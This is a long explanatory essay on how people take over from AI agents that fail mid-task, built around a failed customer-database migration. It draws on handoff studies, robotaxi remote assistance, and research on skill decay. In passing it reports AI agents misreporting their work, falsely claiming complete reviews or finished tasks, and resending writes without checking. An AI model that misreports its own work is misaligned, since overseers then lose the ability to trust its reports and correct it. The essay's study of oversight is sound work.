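All the successors in these experiments were AI models. A comparable experiment in which people continue an interrupted agent's task is hard to find, if one exists. The closest study is *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026). Participants worked on several tasks under time pressure and interruption, then wrote a report for whoever would continue. The researchers combined 13 of these reports with the system's own records and estimated that the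 combination would save the next person more searching than either source alone. The system's records were precise but incomplete, while the reports also contained advice about strategy that no log captured.

Nobody in that study continued the work, so the savings are estimates. Bishop and colleagues also found that a language model that received both sources and wrote a report directly included substantially more misinformation than a procedure that matched the facts one by one, marked conflicts and recorded the source of each fact.

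Better evidence comes from hospitals, where staff hand over patients at every change of shift. Bishop and colleagues cite studies in which medical errors fell significantly after hospitals introduced fixed formats such as I-PASS, which prompt the outgoing staff to cover particular points. That supports fixed fields. But the same format could help an agent's supervisor less, because a doctor who receives a patient knows medicine, while the supervisor may not know databases.

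I expect the savings in effort to carry over to people, since they also have to find out which test failed and why somebody changed a file. The advantage of a complete log over short notes probably won't, because a model can process 87,000 characters almost at once and a person can't. People may well trust a fluent record too much, as some of the models did.

### Separating finished work from remaining work

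A record of the past isn't enough for the successor to know what is left to do. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms which invoice, and the payment goes through, but another model takes over before the receipt is sent. Restarting would pay the invoice twice, and reporting success would leave the receipt unsent. The successor also can't choose a different invoice, because the user has confirmed this one, so fixed progress includes decisions as well as actions.

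Their method has three stages:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, software lists what is fixed and what remains. It works from the original request, the log, the current state and the receipts, meaning evidence that comes from the systems acted upon. The successor can't change this list.
2. The successor writes a complete plan for the remaining work, trying it on an isolated copy of the systems where one is available.
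3. Software compares the plan with the list and rejects it if it omits something or repeats a finished action. Only then can the successor change the real systems, and an item counts as done only when a receipt from the real system confirms it.

The method requires a complete plan because checking each action separately can't reveal an omission. Such a check can block a second payment, but it never runs if the successor doesn't try to send the receipt.

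Deng and colleagues tested this on five sets of tasks in which agents change databases, bookings and similar records. GPT-5.4-mini started the tasks, and GPT-5.5 took over where there was both fixed progress and remaining work. When GPT-5.5 simply continued, the average score was 58.9 per cent. Adding the list raised it to 62.1, requiring a complete plan raised it to 65.4, and checking the plan before any real change raised it to 70.8. The cost fell from $68.82 to $38.80. GPT-5.5 scored 69.6 per cent when it did every task from the beginning, so starting with the weaker model did no apparent harm when the handoff was good.

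In an audit, the list contained 62 of the 68 changes the tasks required. The user had implied the six missing changes without naming them. The method's later checks caught four of these omissions, and the other two led to false reports of completion. So the list keeps a successor from forgetting recorded work, but it doesn't help with work that nobody recorded. The software rejected 43 plans, 25 of which left something out. According to the audit, two of the rejections were unnecessary.

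Two limits of the method matter when an agent has failed. First, it preserves the earlier agent's supported choices without evaluating whether they were good. That makes sense when a cheaper model passes on sound work, but the migration agent's decision to resend rows without checking was bad, and a successor should not inherit it. Second, if an action on the real systems fails midway, the method stops without undoing anything, and a later attempt has to make a new list from the new state.

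### The handoff record for the migration

These studies suggest a handoff record with eight fields. KC and Budathoki's notes cover most of them, and the emphasis on receipts and irreversible effects comes from Deng and colleagues. No one seems to have tested this exact combination. The table shows the record a careful agent would have left when the migration failed partway through batch 52 of a planned 80, with 500 customers in each batch.

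| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Copy 40,000 customers and notify each one after their row is written. Finished when the new system holds 40,000 rows. | Agent |
| Actions with receipts | Batches 1 to 51 and 100 customers of batch 52, with the database's confirmation for each row. 26,000 rows in total. | Software |
| Irreversible effects | 9,000 notices, each with the customer number, time and mail provider's message number. | Software |
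| Pending actions | 16,600 notices in the queue. 14,400 customers to copy: 400 from batch 52 and all of batches 53 to 80. | Software |
| Failed attempts | 650 writes timed out. The agent resent each row once, and the database confirmed the second attempt. | Software, with the agent's reasons |
| Checks run | Row count after each batch, latest 26,000. No count of distinct customers and no comparison of fields with the old system. | Software |
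| Doubts | The first copies of the 650 resent rows may also have arrived. | Agent |
| Next step | Search for customer numbers that occur twice before copying anything else. | Agent |

A supervisor could read this in a minute or two and find the most serious mistake in the first field, where the agent's stopping condition counts rows instead of customers. The fields that software fills in are useful even if the agent writes nothing helpful in the others. An agent that hadn't noticed the problem would probably leave the doubts field empty, but software would still have recorded the 650 resent rows.

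Entries need enough detail to be useful. "Row count checked" would be less useful than the entry in the table, because 52 complete batches would also have produced exactly 26,000 rows. The count doesn't show the duplicates or the 400 customers missing from batch 52.

Changes to settings, such as a database rule that the agent switched off, belong among the actions, along with the old values.

Software, rather than the agent, should update the record after every batch, because an agent that crashes can't write a handover note and one that has lost track of its task will write a poor one. The record then works like the controller that keeps running while a person has control. Once the supervisor takes over, their actions should go into the same record, or an agent that resumes later will have no record of them.

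### How to collect receipts

A useful receipt identifies exactly what changed and is stored where the agent can't edit it. For a notice, it could be the mail provider's message number, the time, and the customer number.

To deal with timeouts, software can log each action just before the agent attempts it and add the receipt afterwards. If the agent fails, logged actions with a receipt are done, those without one are uncertain, and actions that aren't in the log never started. A successor has to look up the uncertain actions in the receiving system before repeating any of them.

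In the migration, this would have left 650 uncertain writes. If the agent had looked up those customer numbers before resending, it would have found 400 rows already saved and resent only the other 250, with no duplicates. Some systems support an even simpler remedy, in which the agent attaches a unique number to each request and the receiving system ignores a request whose number it has already processed. This would be especially useful for notices.

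Receipts should also be easy to open. In a hospital study that Bishop and colleagues cite, junior doctors preparing for a handover were more likely to rely on memory for information that took longer to check, and made more errors as a result. A supervisor is more likely to check the agent's claims if each claim links to its receipt than if the supervisor has to ask a colleague for access to the mail provider.

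### Controls for the person taking over

Even with a perfect record of the agent's work, a supervisor needs ways to act on it. The agent, or the software around it, should offer a pause control, an editable plan and checkpoints. The supervisor also needs tools for doing the work directly.

The pause control should stop the agent at the next step boundary and then show which step finished last. The wait depends on how the developer divided the work. If each step is a batch that takes 20 seconds, the supervisor waits 20 seconds at most. If the agent copied all 40,000 customers in one step, the wait could be almost 27 minutes, and the supervisor would have to choose between waiting and killing the program halfway.

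An editable plan lets the supervisor change the work without doing it themselves. For example, they could replace "resend after a timeout" with "look up the customer number after a timeout, and resend only if it is missing". This works only if the agent follows the edited plan. Many agents display a plan only to inform the user, so editing it changes nothing. Software could also check the edited plan against the list of remaining work, as Deng and colleagues do. If the supervisor told the agent to continue from batch 53, the check would show that the plan left out the 400 remaining customers of batch 52.

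A checkpoint is a saved state to which the supervisor can return. It has to include the new database, the agent's list of moved customers and the notice queue, all from the same moment. If the supervisor restored only the database, the agent's list would show customers as moved when their rows no longer existed. With a checkpoint every ten batches, returning to the last one would mean repeating at most about three and a half minutes of copying.

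Notices sent to customers since the checkpoint are the main problem, because they may describe records that the rollback has removed. The agent could hold the notices for each group of ten batches until the supervisor or an automatic check had approved the group. The automatic comparison of rows with customers would then catch duplicates before anyone in the group received a notice. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent complete a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, and that it get explicit approval before a consequential action.

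The supervisor also needs the same tools and permissions as the agent. Entering the remaining 14,400 customers by hand on a form, at two minutes each, would take 480 hours, or 12 working weeks. With the agent's copying program, the supervisor could run one batch, inspect it and run the next. Developers often build tools that only an agent can call, so they have to provide a version that a person can run too, preferably with a preview that changes nothing.

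The permissions should belong to the supervisor's own account, because freezing the agent's credentials during the halt also locks out a supervisor who relies on the agent's password. Somebody has to set up and test this access before the task starts. A supervisor who has never managed a database shouldn't necessarily have unlimited power to change one. A copying tool restricted to one batch at a time is safer.

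### Comments while the agent is working

The record and the controls are for a supervisor who already knows that something is wrong. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) was more concerned with the time before people notice a problem. He argued that automated cockpits caused trouble because they gave crews too little feedback, not because they were overautomated.

One of Norman's cases is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggests that if the first officer had been flying by hand, the officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have started looking for the cause.

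The information was already in the cockpit, because the autopilot works by moving the same controls that the pilots use. In another of Norman's cases, a fuel leak had made one wing heavier, and the autopilot had turned the control wheel to compensate. Nobody noticed the wheel until the second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-enactment, the second officer also missed the wheel, even though he had read the accident report. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that making information available doesn't ensure that people notice it.

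Norman wrote that nobody yet knew how to make automatic equipment comment as a good colleague would. To do so in general, rather than for one foreseen fault, a device would need to understand the implications of its actions. Language models have partly removed this obstacle, because an agent can easily write that it is resending more and more rows. But it may not do so, and coding agents often misreport their own work. It is safer for software to count the resent rows and for the agent to explain the change. A message might read "30 rows resent in this batch, compared with 2 in the first ten batches".

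Too many comments become a nuisance. Norman complained about cockpits in which each instrument had its own single-threshold alarm, and thought most attempts at continual feedback irritated people as much as they informed them. For the migration, one line per batch would make 80 lines, and the software could highlight only those where something had changed.

A regular line per batch is also useful, even when it contains nothing new, because people may not notice that an agent has failed if it normally works for an hour without a message. A similar difficulty arose in 1979, when a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer hadn't realised, partly because this captain rarely answered callouts even when he was well. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach,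 and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

### Whether more transparency helps

The evidence is mixed on whether supervisors benefit from seeing everything, including the agent's reasoning. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which transparency and displays of uncertainty helped people rely on a system appropriately in some tasks. Explanations alone were often insufficient, and sometimes made people rely on the system too much, especially when the explanations were hard to follow or only made the answer seem more plausible. Mitchell and colleagues add that an explanation can be wrong and can anchor readers before they have formed their own opinion.

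These findings are mostly about people deciding whether to accept a system's advice, and they concern explanations more than facts. A count of distinct customers can't persuade anyone that a bad decision was reasonable, which is another reason for a supervisor to look at the receipts and counts before reading the agent's account. Nobody appears to have tested this order with people taking over from agents.

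Richard and colleagues point out that a log can show which actions an agent took and which stored information it used, but not which of these changed its behaviour. To investigate further, developers can replay a run, giving the agent the recorded replies instead of contacting the real systems. The supervisor could replay a batch from the migration without its timeouts to see whether the duplicates still appeared. If they did, something other than the resending must have caused them. A replay can use only what the software recorded, so it may miss a cause outside the log.

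Software can also check the agent's account before a person reads it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing summaries with the raw log of actions to find where they differ. Comparing summaries with receipts would also catch actions that the agent logged but that never took effect. Advani similarly recommends checking claims against the state of the system. If the migration agent reported that it had moved 26,000 customers, the software would show the database's figure of 25,600 beside the claim.

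## Choosing between redirecting the agent and doing the work by hand

Once the supervisor knows the state of the migration, they have to decide who finishes it. A person or an agent could remove the 400 duplicates, copy the remaining 14,400 customers and release the notices. The supervisor can do anything from giving a one-line correction to doing all the work themselves.

| Choice | In the migration | What speaks for it | What it demands of the person |
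|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the goal | Define success as 40,000 different customer numbers, not 40,000 rows | Takes a minute and corrects the agent's aim | Knowing what the agent misunderstood |
| Change the plan | Clean up before copying, and look up the customer after every timeout | Corrects every later batch and keeps the agent's speed | Understanding the order of the work |
| Correct one step | Copy the 400 missing customers of batch 52, then let the agent continue | Little work if the fault is isolated | Skill with the tools, and evidence that the fault is isolated |
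| Finish by hand | Remove the duplicates and run the copying program batch by batch | Doesn't rely on the agent that failed | Skill, access and time |
| Roll back and redo | Empty the new system and start again with a better plan | Also removes faults that nobody has found | A tested checkpoint, and an answer to the notices already sent |
| Pass it on | Give the record to another agent or a database specialist | Brings in abilities that are missing | A good briefing, and knowing whom to ask |
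| Abandon it | Keep the old system | Limits the loss if the goal is no longer worth the cost | Authority to drop the goal |

The choices at the top of the table take the least work, but they fail if they don't correct the layer where the fault began. If the supervisor deletes the duplicates but lets the agent keep resending rows, and the new system keeps timing out at the same rate, the agent will create about 225 more duplicates among the remaining customers. Restating the goal would make the agent notice the shortfall at the end, but only a change to the plan would prevent the duplicates.

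To change the plan, people need an agent that pauses where a change is possible. In *Position*, a paper on coding agents, Wang, Yang and colleagues call these places control points. They want agents to identify them so that people can redirect part of the work while the agent still handles the low-level actions. They think current agents support this weakly, so people are left to accept or reject a plan the agent has already carried out.

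Abandoning the task takes work too, because the company would have 25,600 customers' records in a system it no longer wants, and 9,000 people would already have read that their records had moved.

### Comparing the costs in minutes

A rough calculation can help with the choice. The figures below are invented and count only the supervisor's own minutes.

- **Finishing by hand** takes 120 minutes. There is a 10 per cent chance that the agent left a hidden fault, which would take another 300 minutes to repair. The expected cost is 120 + 0.1 × 300 = 150 minutes.
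- **Rolling back** takes 165 minutes, including correcting the notices already sent. A fresh start removes most hidden faults, so the chance of one falls to 2 per cent. The expected cost is 165 + 0.02 × 300 = 171 minutes.
- **Re-instructing** takes 40 minutes, to write the new instruction and check the result. There is a 40 per cent chance that it fails and the supervisor has to finish by hand after all. The expected cost is 40 + 0.4 × 150 = 100 minutes.

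Re-instructing is the cheapest, although it fails two times in five. If $p$ is its chance of failure, it stays cheaper than finishing by hand as long as

$$40 + 150p < 150, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \frac{110}{150} \approx 73\%.$$

This calculation favors the agent because it assumes that every attempt that seems to succeed really did, and that a failed attempt leaves everything as it was. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

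| Assumption | Expected cost of re-instructing | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | Re-instruct |
| 10% of apparent successes contain the hidden fault | 118 | Re-instruct |
| A failed attempt damages only the database, which the supervisor can roll back | At most 108 | Re-instruct |
| A failed attempt adds 200 minutes of damage that a rollback can't undo | 180 | Finish by hand |
| The agent has already failed one re-instruction | 156 | Finish by hand |

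Damage to the database has a limited effect because the supervisor can always use the 171-minute rollback instead of repairing it. Damage that nobody can undo, such as another few thousand wrong notices, has no such limit. If a failed attempt adds an average of 125 minutes' worth of this damage, finishing by hand and re-instructing are equally good, and above that finishing by hand is better. The supervisor can avoid most of this risk by saving a checkpoint before re-instructing the agent and keeping the notices suspended until someone has checked the result.

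The last row covers repeated attempts. Suppose a good instruction fails 10 per cent of the time on five faults in eight and 90 per cent of the time on the other three, which gives the 40 per cent chance of failure overall. If the first attempt fails, the fault is probably one of the harder ones, and a second attempt has a 77.5 per cent chance of failing. That is above the 73 per cent limit, so with these figures the supervisor should re-instruct the agent once and take over if that fails.

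Elapsed time matters as well as minutes of attention. Sending 9,000 corrections at 50 a minute takes three hours. Nobody has to watch, but those hours would use up most of the 4 hours and 40 minutes the company had to spare before its nine o'clock deadline.

The comparison also depends on the supervisor's skill. A supervisor who has never moved a database might need 600 minutes to do it by hand instead of 120. Re-instructing the agent would then be faster on average unless its chance of failure exceeded about 94 per cent. Supervisors with less skill therefore have more reason to keep using the agent, even though they are less able to check its work.

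### Whether another agent should take over

Much of the research on handoffs, including the studies by KC and Budathoki and by Deng and colleagues, treats another agent as the default replacement for one that fails. There are some strong reasons for this. A second agent can read a long log almost instantly, is available at night, and needs no practice to maintain its skills. If the first agent was a cheap model, a better one may succeed where it failed. The supervisor's 120 minutes of work by hand may then seem wasted.

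A second agent may have the same blind spots as the first, because models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes, such as the false claims of complete file reviews that Smyth and colleagues recorded. It also starts from the failed agent's files and notes, which can mislead it. Even with the most helpful kind of record, the successors that KC and Budathoki tested finished only 24 to 28 per cent of the tasks that were still unfinished. Their failure rate of 72 to 76 per cent is close to the limit in the invented example, though the models were small and the programming tasks were not easy.

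A second agent may also lack the authority the problem requires, for example to decide whether the company apologises to customers or moves its deadline. The first agent's failure is a poor reason to give the next one more permissions.

Finally, the cause may lie outside the task. A person or another agent taking over from the migration agent will hit the same timeouts, and fixing the new system is the job of whoever runs it.

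People currently do most of the later work on code that agents write. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that agents made 11.4 per cent of the commits (saved sets of changes) that modified agent code written under human supervision, and 14.3 per cent of those that modified code by Devin, a coding agent. Agents other than Devin made only three of the 88 agent modifications to Devin's code. Counting follow-up pull requests (proposals to change the code) instead of commits raises the agents' share for Devin's code to 25.5 per cent. These figures describe current practice in ordinary maintenance, not recovery from failure, and they don't show what works best.

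The replies show that a person has to decide what went wrong, what the company owes its customers and what the next agent may do. They don't show that a person should also copy the 14,400 customer records. A second agent, preferably a different model, can do that, with software checking its receipts.

### People who guide a car without driving it

Companies that run driverless vehicles divide the work in a similar way. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote specialists can give a truck information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. The truck acts on the advice only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

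Waymo's robotaxis work on the same principle. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as a construction zone, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who might suggest a path around the obstacle, which the car can reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants do not continuously monitor any car. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo's letter to Markey adds that the car remains in control while it waits and resolves most of its questions itself before anyone replies.

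Some companies can move a stuck self-driving car remotely. A specially trained Waymo employee can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though by February 2026 nobody had used this outside training. Tesla allows its remote operators to take direct control as a last resort, when the car is nearly stopped, and to drive it at no more than 10 miles an hour.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that guiding a car can be so clearly separated from driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a person still performs some of it. In terms of the layers of control, an assistant who suggests a path does some of the monitoring and regulating, while the car does all the tracking. California's April 2026 rules distinguish remote drivers, who perform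 the driving task, from remote assistants, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*

The car's ability to reject a remote assistant's advice is an imperfect safeguard. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car that requests help with a situation it cannot resolve may also have trouble detecting a wrong answer. It is hard to judge how often this matters because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

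On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. The company told its cars to pull over and paused the service.

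*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so fewer cars may have been involved. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that an ambulance was delayed 40 minutes. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports at least one 53-minute wait.

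Answering the cars' requests one at a time might not have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to move particular cars first. The instruction to pull over changed the plan for the whole fleet at once. Waymo also began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That reduces requests, but relies more on each car to judge the junction correctly.

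Someone supervising several software agents could face the same problem if a shared password expired and every agent asked for help. Fixing the password is better than answering each agent in turn.

Remote advice also failed to get some cars moving, and people had to come and drive them away, so a company that relies on guidance still needs someone who can do the driving. California's rules have since moved towards more hands-on help. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* lists a 30-second response time for first responders' calls, access to manual override and training for remote staff. According to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), a new law will require remote drivers and local support from 2028, with fines of up to $10,000 for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

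### Handing the work back

An agent may take over again after the supervisor has done some of the work by hand. Suppose the supervisor removes the 400 duplicates, copies the 400 missing customers of batch 52 and gives the remaining batches to the agent. The new system then holds 26,000 rows, the same number as when the agent failed. An agent that checks only the row count would find nothing changed, resume in the middle of batch 52 and copy those 400 customers again.

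The supervisor therefore has to tell the agent:

- **The current state.** Batches 1 to 52 are complete, with one row for each of 26,000 customers.
- **What the person changed, and why.** Besides repairing the rows, the supervisor has switched on the database rule that allows one row per customer number. The agent must leave it on, even if it causes errors.
- **What must not happen again.** The 9,000 customers who have received a notice must not get another.
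- **What remains.** There are 14,000 customers to copy and 31,000 notices to send, 17,000 of them to customers who have already moved.
- **What to do differently.** After a timeout, the agent should look up the customer before resending the row.
- **When to stop.** The task is finished when the new system holds 40,000 different customer numbers and each customer has had one notice. If the database rejects a row, the agent should stop and ask.

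The agent's old plan and list of moved customers also need updating, or the agent will have two conflicting accounts of the same task. The supervisor should restore only the permissions that the remaining work needs.

People often change things while an agent is working, even without formally taking over. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Touch* that users changed the shared code in 59.0 per cent of the real coding sessions in the SWE-chat collection. They then tested how well agents cope with such changes, using 200 programming tasks and nine models. While an agent worked, the software inserted a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the task, along with a message presenting it as the user's. The edits averaged seven changed lines, and the researchers checked that each one would make even the correct solution fail unless the agent dealt with it.

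The edits lowered the average share of tasks solved by 7.7 percentage points, with losses from 1.3 to 16.5 points. The table shows some of the models:

| Model | Solved working alone | Solved with conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

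A model's score when working alone did not reliably predict how well it handled the edits. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third without the edits and eighth with them. The two strongest models lost few points on these tasks, but they lost 10 and 8 points on 25 longer tasks from another collection.

The interruption itself did little harm. When the inserted edits were compatible with the task, the average for seven of the models changed by 0.1 points. Wrong edits caused the difficulty. Tan and colleagues examined runs in which a model failed after conflicting edits on a task it had solved alone. In 63.3 per cent of these runs, the user's faulty code was still in effect at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 more often removed the faulty code but replaced it with another mistake.

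Telling the agent about an edit didn't reliably help. In a comparison of four models, GLM 5.1 lost 4.0 points without a message about the edit and 1.5 points with one. The other three did slightly worse with the message, including MiniMax M2.7, which lost 12.0 points instead of 9.5.

These edits were deliberately wrong, but a supervisor's repairs are usually meant to be right, so an agent should normally keep them. The results matter most when the person taking over makes a mistake, as someone tired and new to the task is quite likely to do. If the supervisor's clean-up script had deleted three customers' only records, an agent that accepted the current state would never restore them. The same tendency could lead a second agent to accept a failed agent's work. Tan and colleagues did not test a handback note like the one above, which might work better than the messages they used.

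The supervisor can have the agent check the state itself before it changes anything. With read-only access, the agent could count rows and customer numbers, compare them with the old system and list every difference from the note. The supervisor then lets it copy batch 53 with the notices still suspended. The new system should then hold 26,500 rows and 26,500 customer numbers. If either count is off, the fault is confined to one batch, and nobody has received a notice about it.

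## Keeping people able to do the work themselves

In the cost comparison for the migration, a skilled supervisor needed 120 minutes to finish by hand, and one who had never moved a database needed 600. A supervisor can end up in the slower group for three reasons:

- **The skill has decayed.** They used to move databases, have left the work to agents for three years, and now make mistakes they would once have caught. Regular practice could have prevented this.
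- **The skill never formed.** They have always had an agent do the work. Practice sessions for experts won't help, because they need to learn the job from the beginning.
- **The skill is intact but slow to recall.** They spend 40 minutes remembering how to compare two tables and then do it correctly. A checklist and a halted agent may be all they need.

All three people may look equally lost in the first half hour of a takeover, so a company that wants to know which problem it has should probably watch their second attempt as well as their first.

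### How knowledge depends on use

All three problems fit Bainbridge's argument that people gain and keep skills by doing the work. Her example of knowledge fading without use was a school subject that someone once passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since.

She doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Trainees who hear the theory without practical exercises understand little of it, because they have no framework that gives it meaning. They also don't connect it with the situations where they would need it on the job. By this reasoning, a manual on database repair would be of little help to a supervisor who had never repaired a database.

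Her warning that later operators would lack the skills of the former manual ones is also a reason for caution about a good record of takeovers. Many of today's supervisors learned their work before agents could do it. If they take over successfully because of experience from earlier jobs, their company may wrongly credit its current arrangement. Their successors could fail under the same arrangement, after the people who might have taught them have left.

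### What airline pilots had kept

Some skills last much longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They had flown 17,844 hours on average, with 73 per cent of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a stored route from one waypoint to the next. A pilot working with the experimenters sat in the other seat and carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

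To test hand flying, the researchers had each pilot fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away. The pilots flew all three twice by hand, once with guidance bars and automatic thrust and once using only the basic instruments. They also flew the arrival on autopilot for comparison. The table shows how often they missed an assignment during the arrival, out of 48 in each cell.

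| Error during the arrival | Autopilot | By hand with guidance | By hand from basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| More than 10 knots off the assigned speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. The few pilots who strayed from the landing path noticed quickly and broke off the approach. Pilots had more trouble in the hectic missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues describe the overall loss as "rustiness". Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off, so their hand-flying skills had survived with very little practice.

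The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons on the ground. Every pilot had trained with beacons, but none still practised with them.

| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for a missed approach | 7 of 16 |
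| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the heading for a missed approach | 6 of 16 |

The pilots also missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. Only one of the 16 completed the flight without any of these errors. They still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four of them read an altitude aloud from the chart and then didn't descend to it.

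In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the system that reports instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Flew into trouble | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator is skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

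"Trouble" here means straying from the assigned altitude or heading or, in the airspeed case, setting off the stall warning. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't then compare instruments. With the airspeed fault, the kind that began the Air France 447 accident, half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

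About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent when flying from the basic instruments. Mind-wandering showed no relation to hand-flying errors, but pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their navigation and diagnostic skills if they use their free time to follow the flight, and lose them if they leave the work to the computer.

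With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't establish that mind-wandering caused the errors, since an inattentive person may be prone to both. The researchers had no scores for the same pilots from before they relied on automation, so they inferred the decline from what the pilots said about their early training.

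An older experiment did measure forgetting over time. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, provided they had learned it well. They had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations. American rules now reflect this difference: a pilot without passengers can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months.

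Taking over a migration uses hardly any of the skills that last without practice. The supervisor has to remember the order of a repair, keep track of which batches are complete, and recognise that 26,000 rows may not represent 26,000 customers. If the aviation results carry over, these abilities could fade within months. A supervisor who still types database commands fluently could then seem more capable than they are.

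### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The best-known recent evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent for the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

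The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so changes in the patients, the season or the doctors' working conditions could have contributed to the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

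| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. The inexperienced doctors also had about a year and a half to improve between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

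The studies also differ in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Doctors used to a prompt might search less carefully on days without one and readjust later. Even a temporary weakness matters for someone taking over from an agent, because a takeover happens during routine AI use, as the Polish measurements did.

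### Do programmers learn what an AI does for them?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment on skills that people never acquire. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

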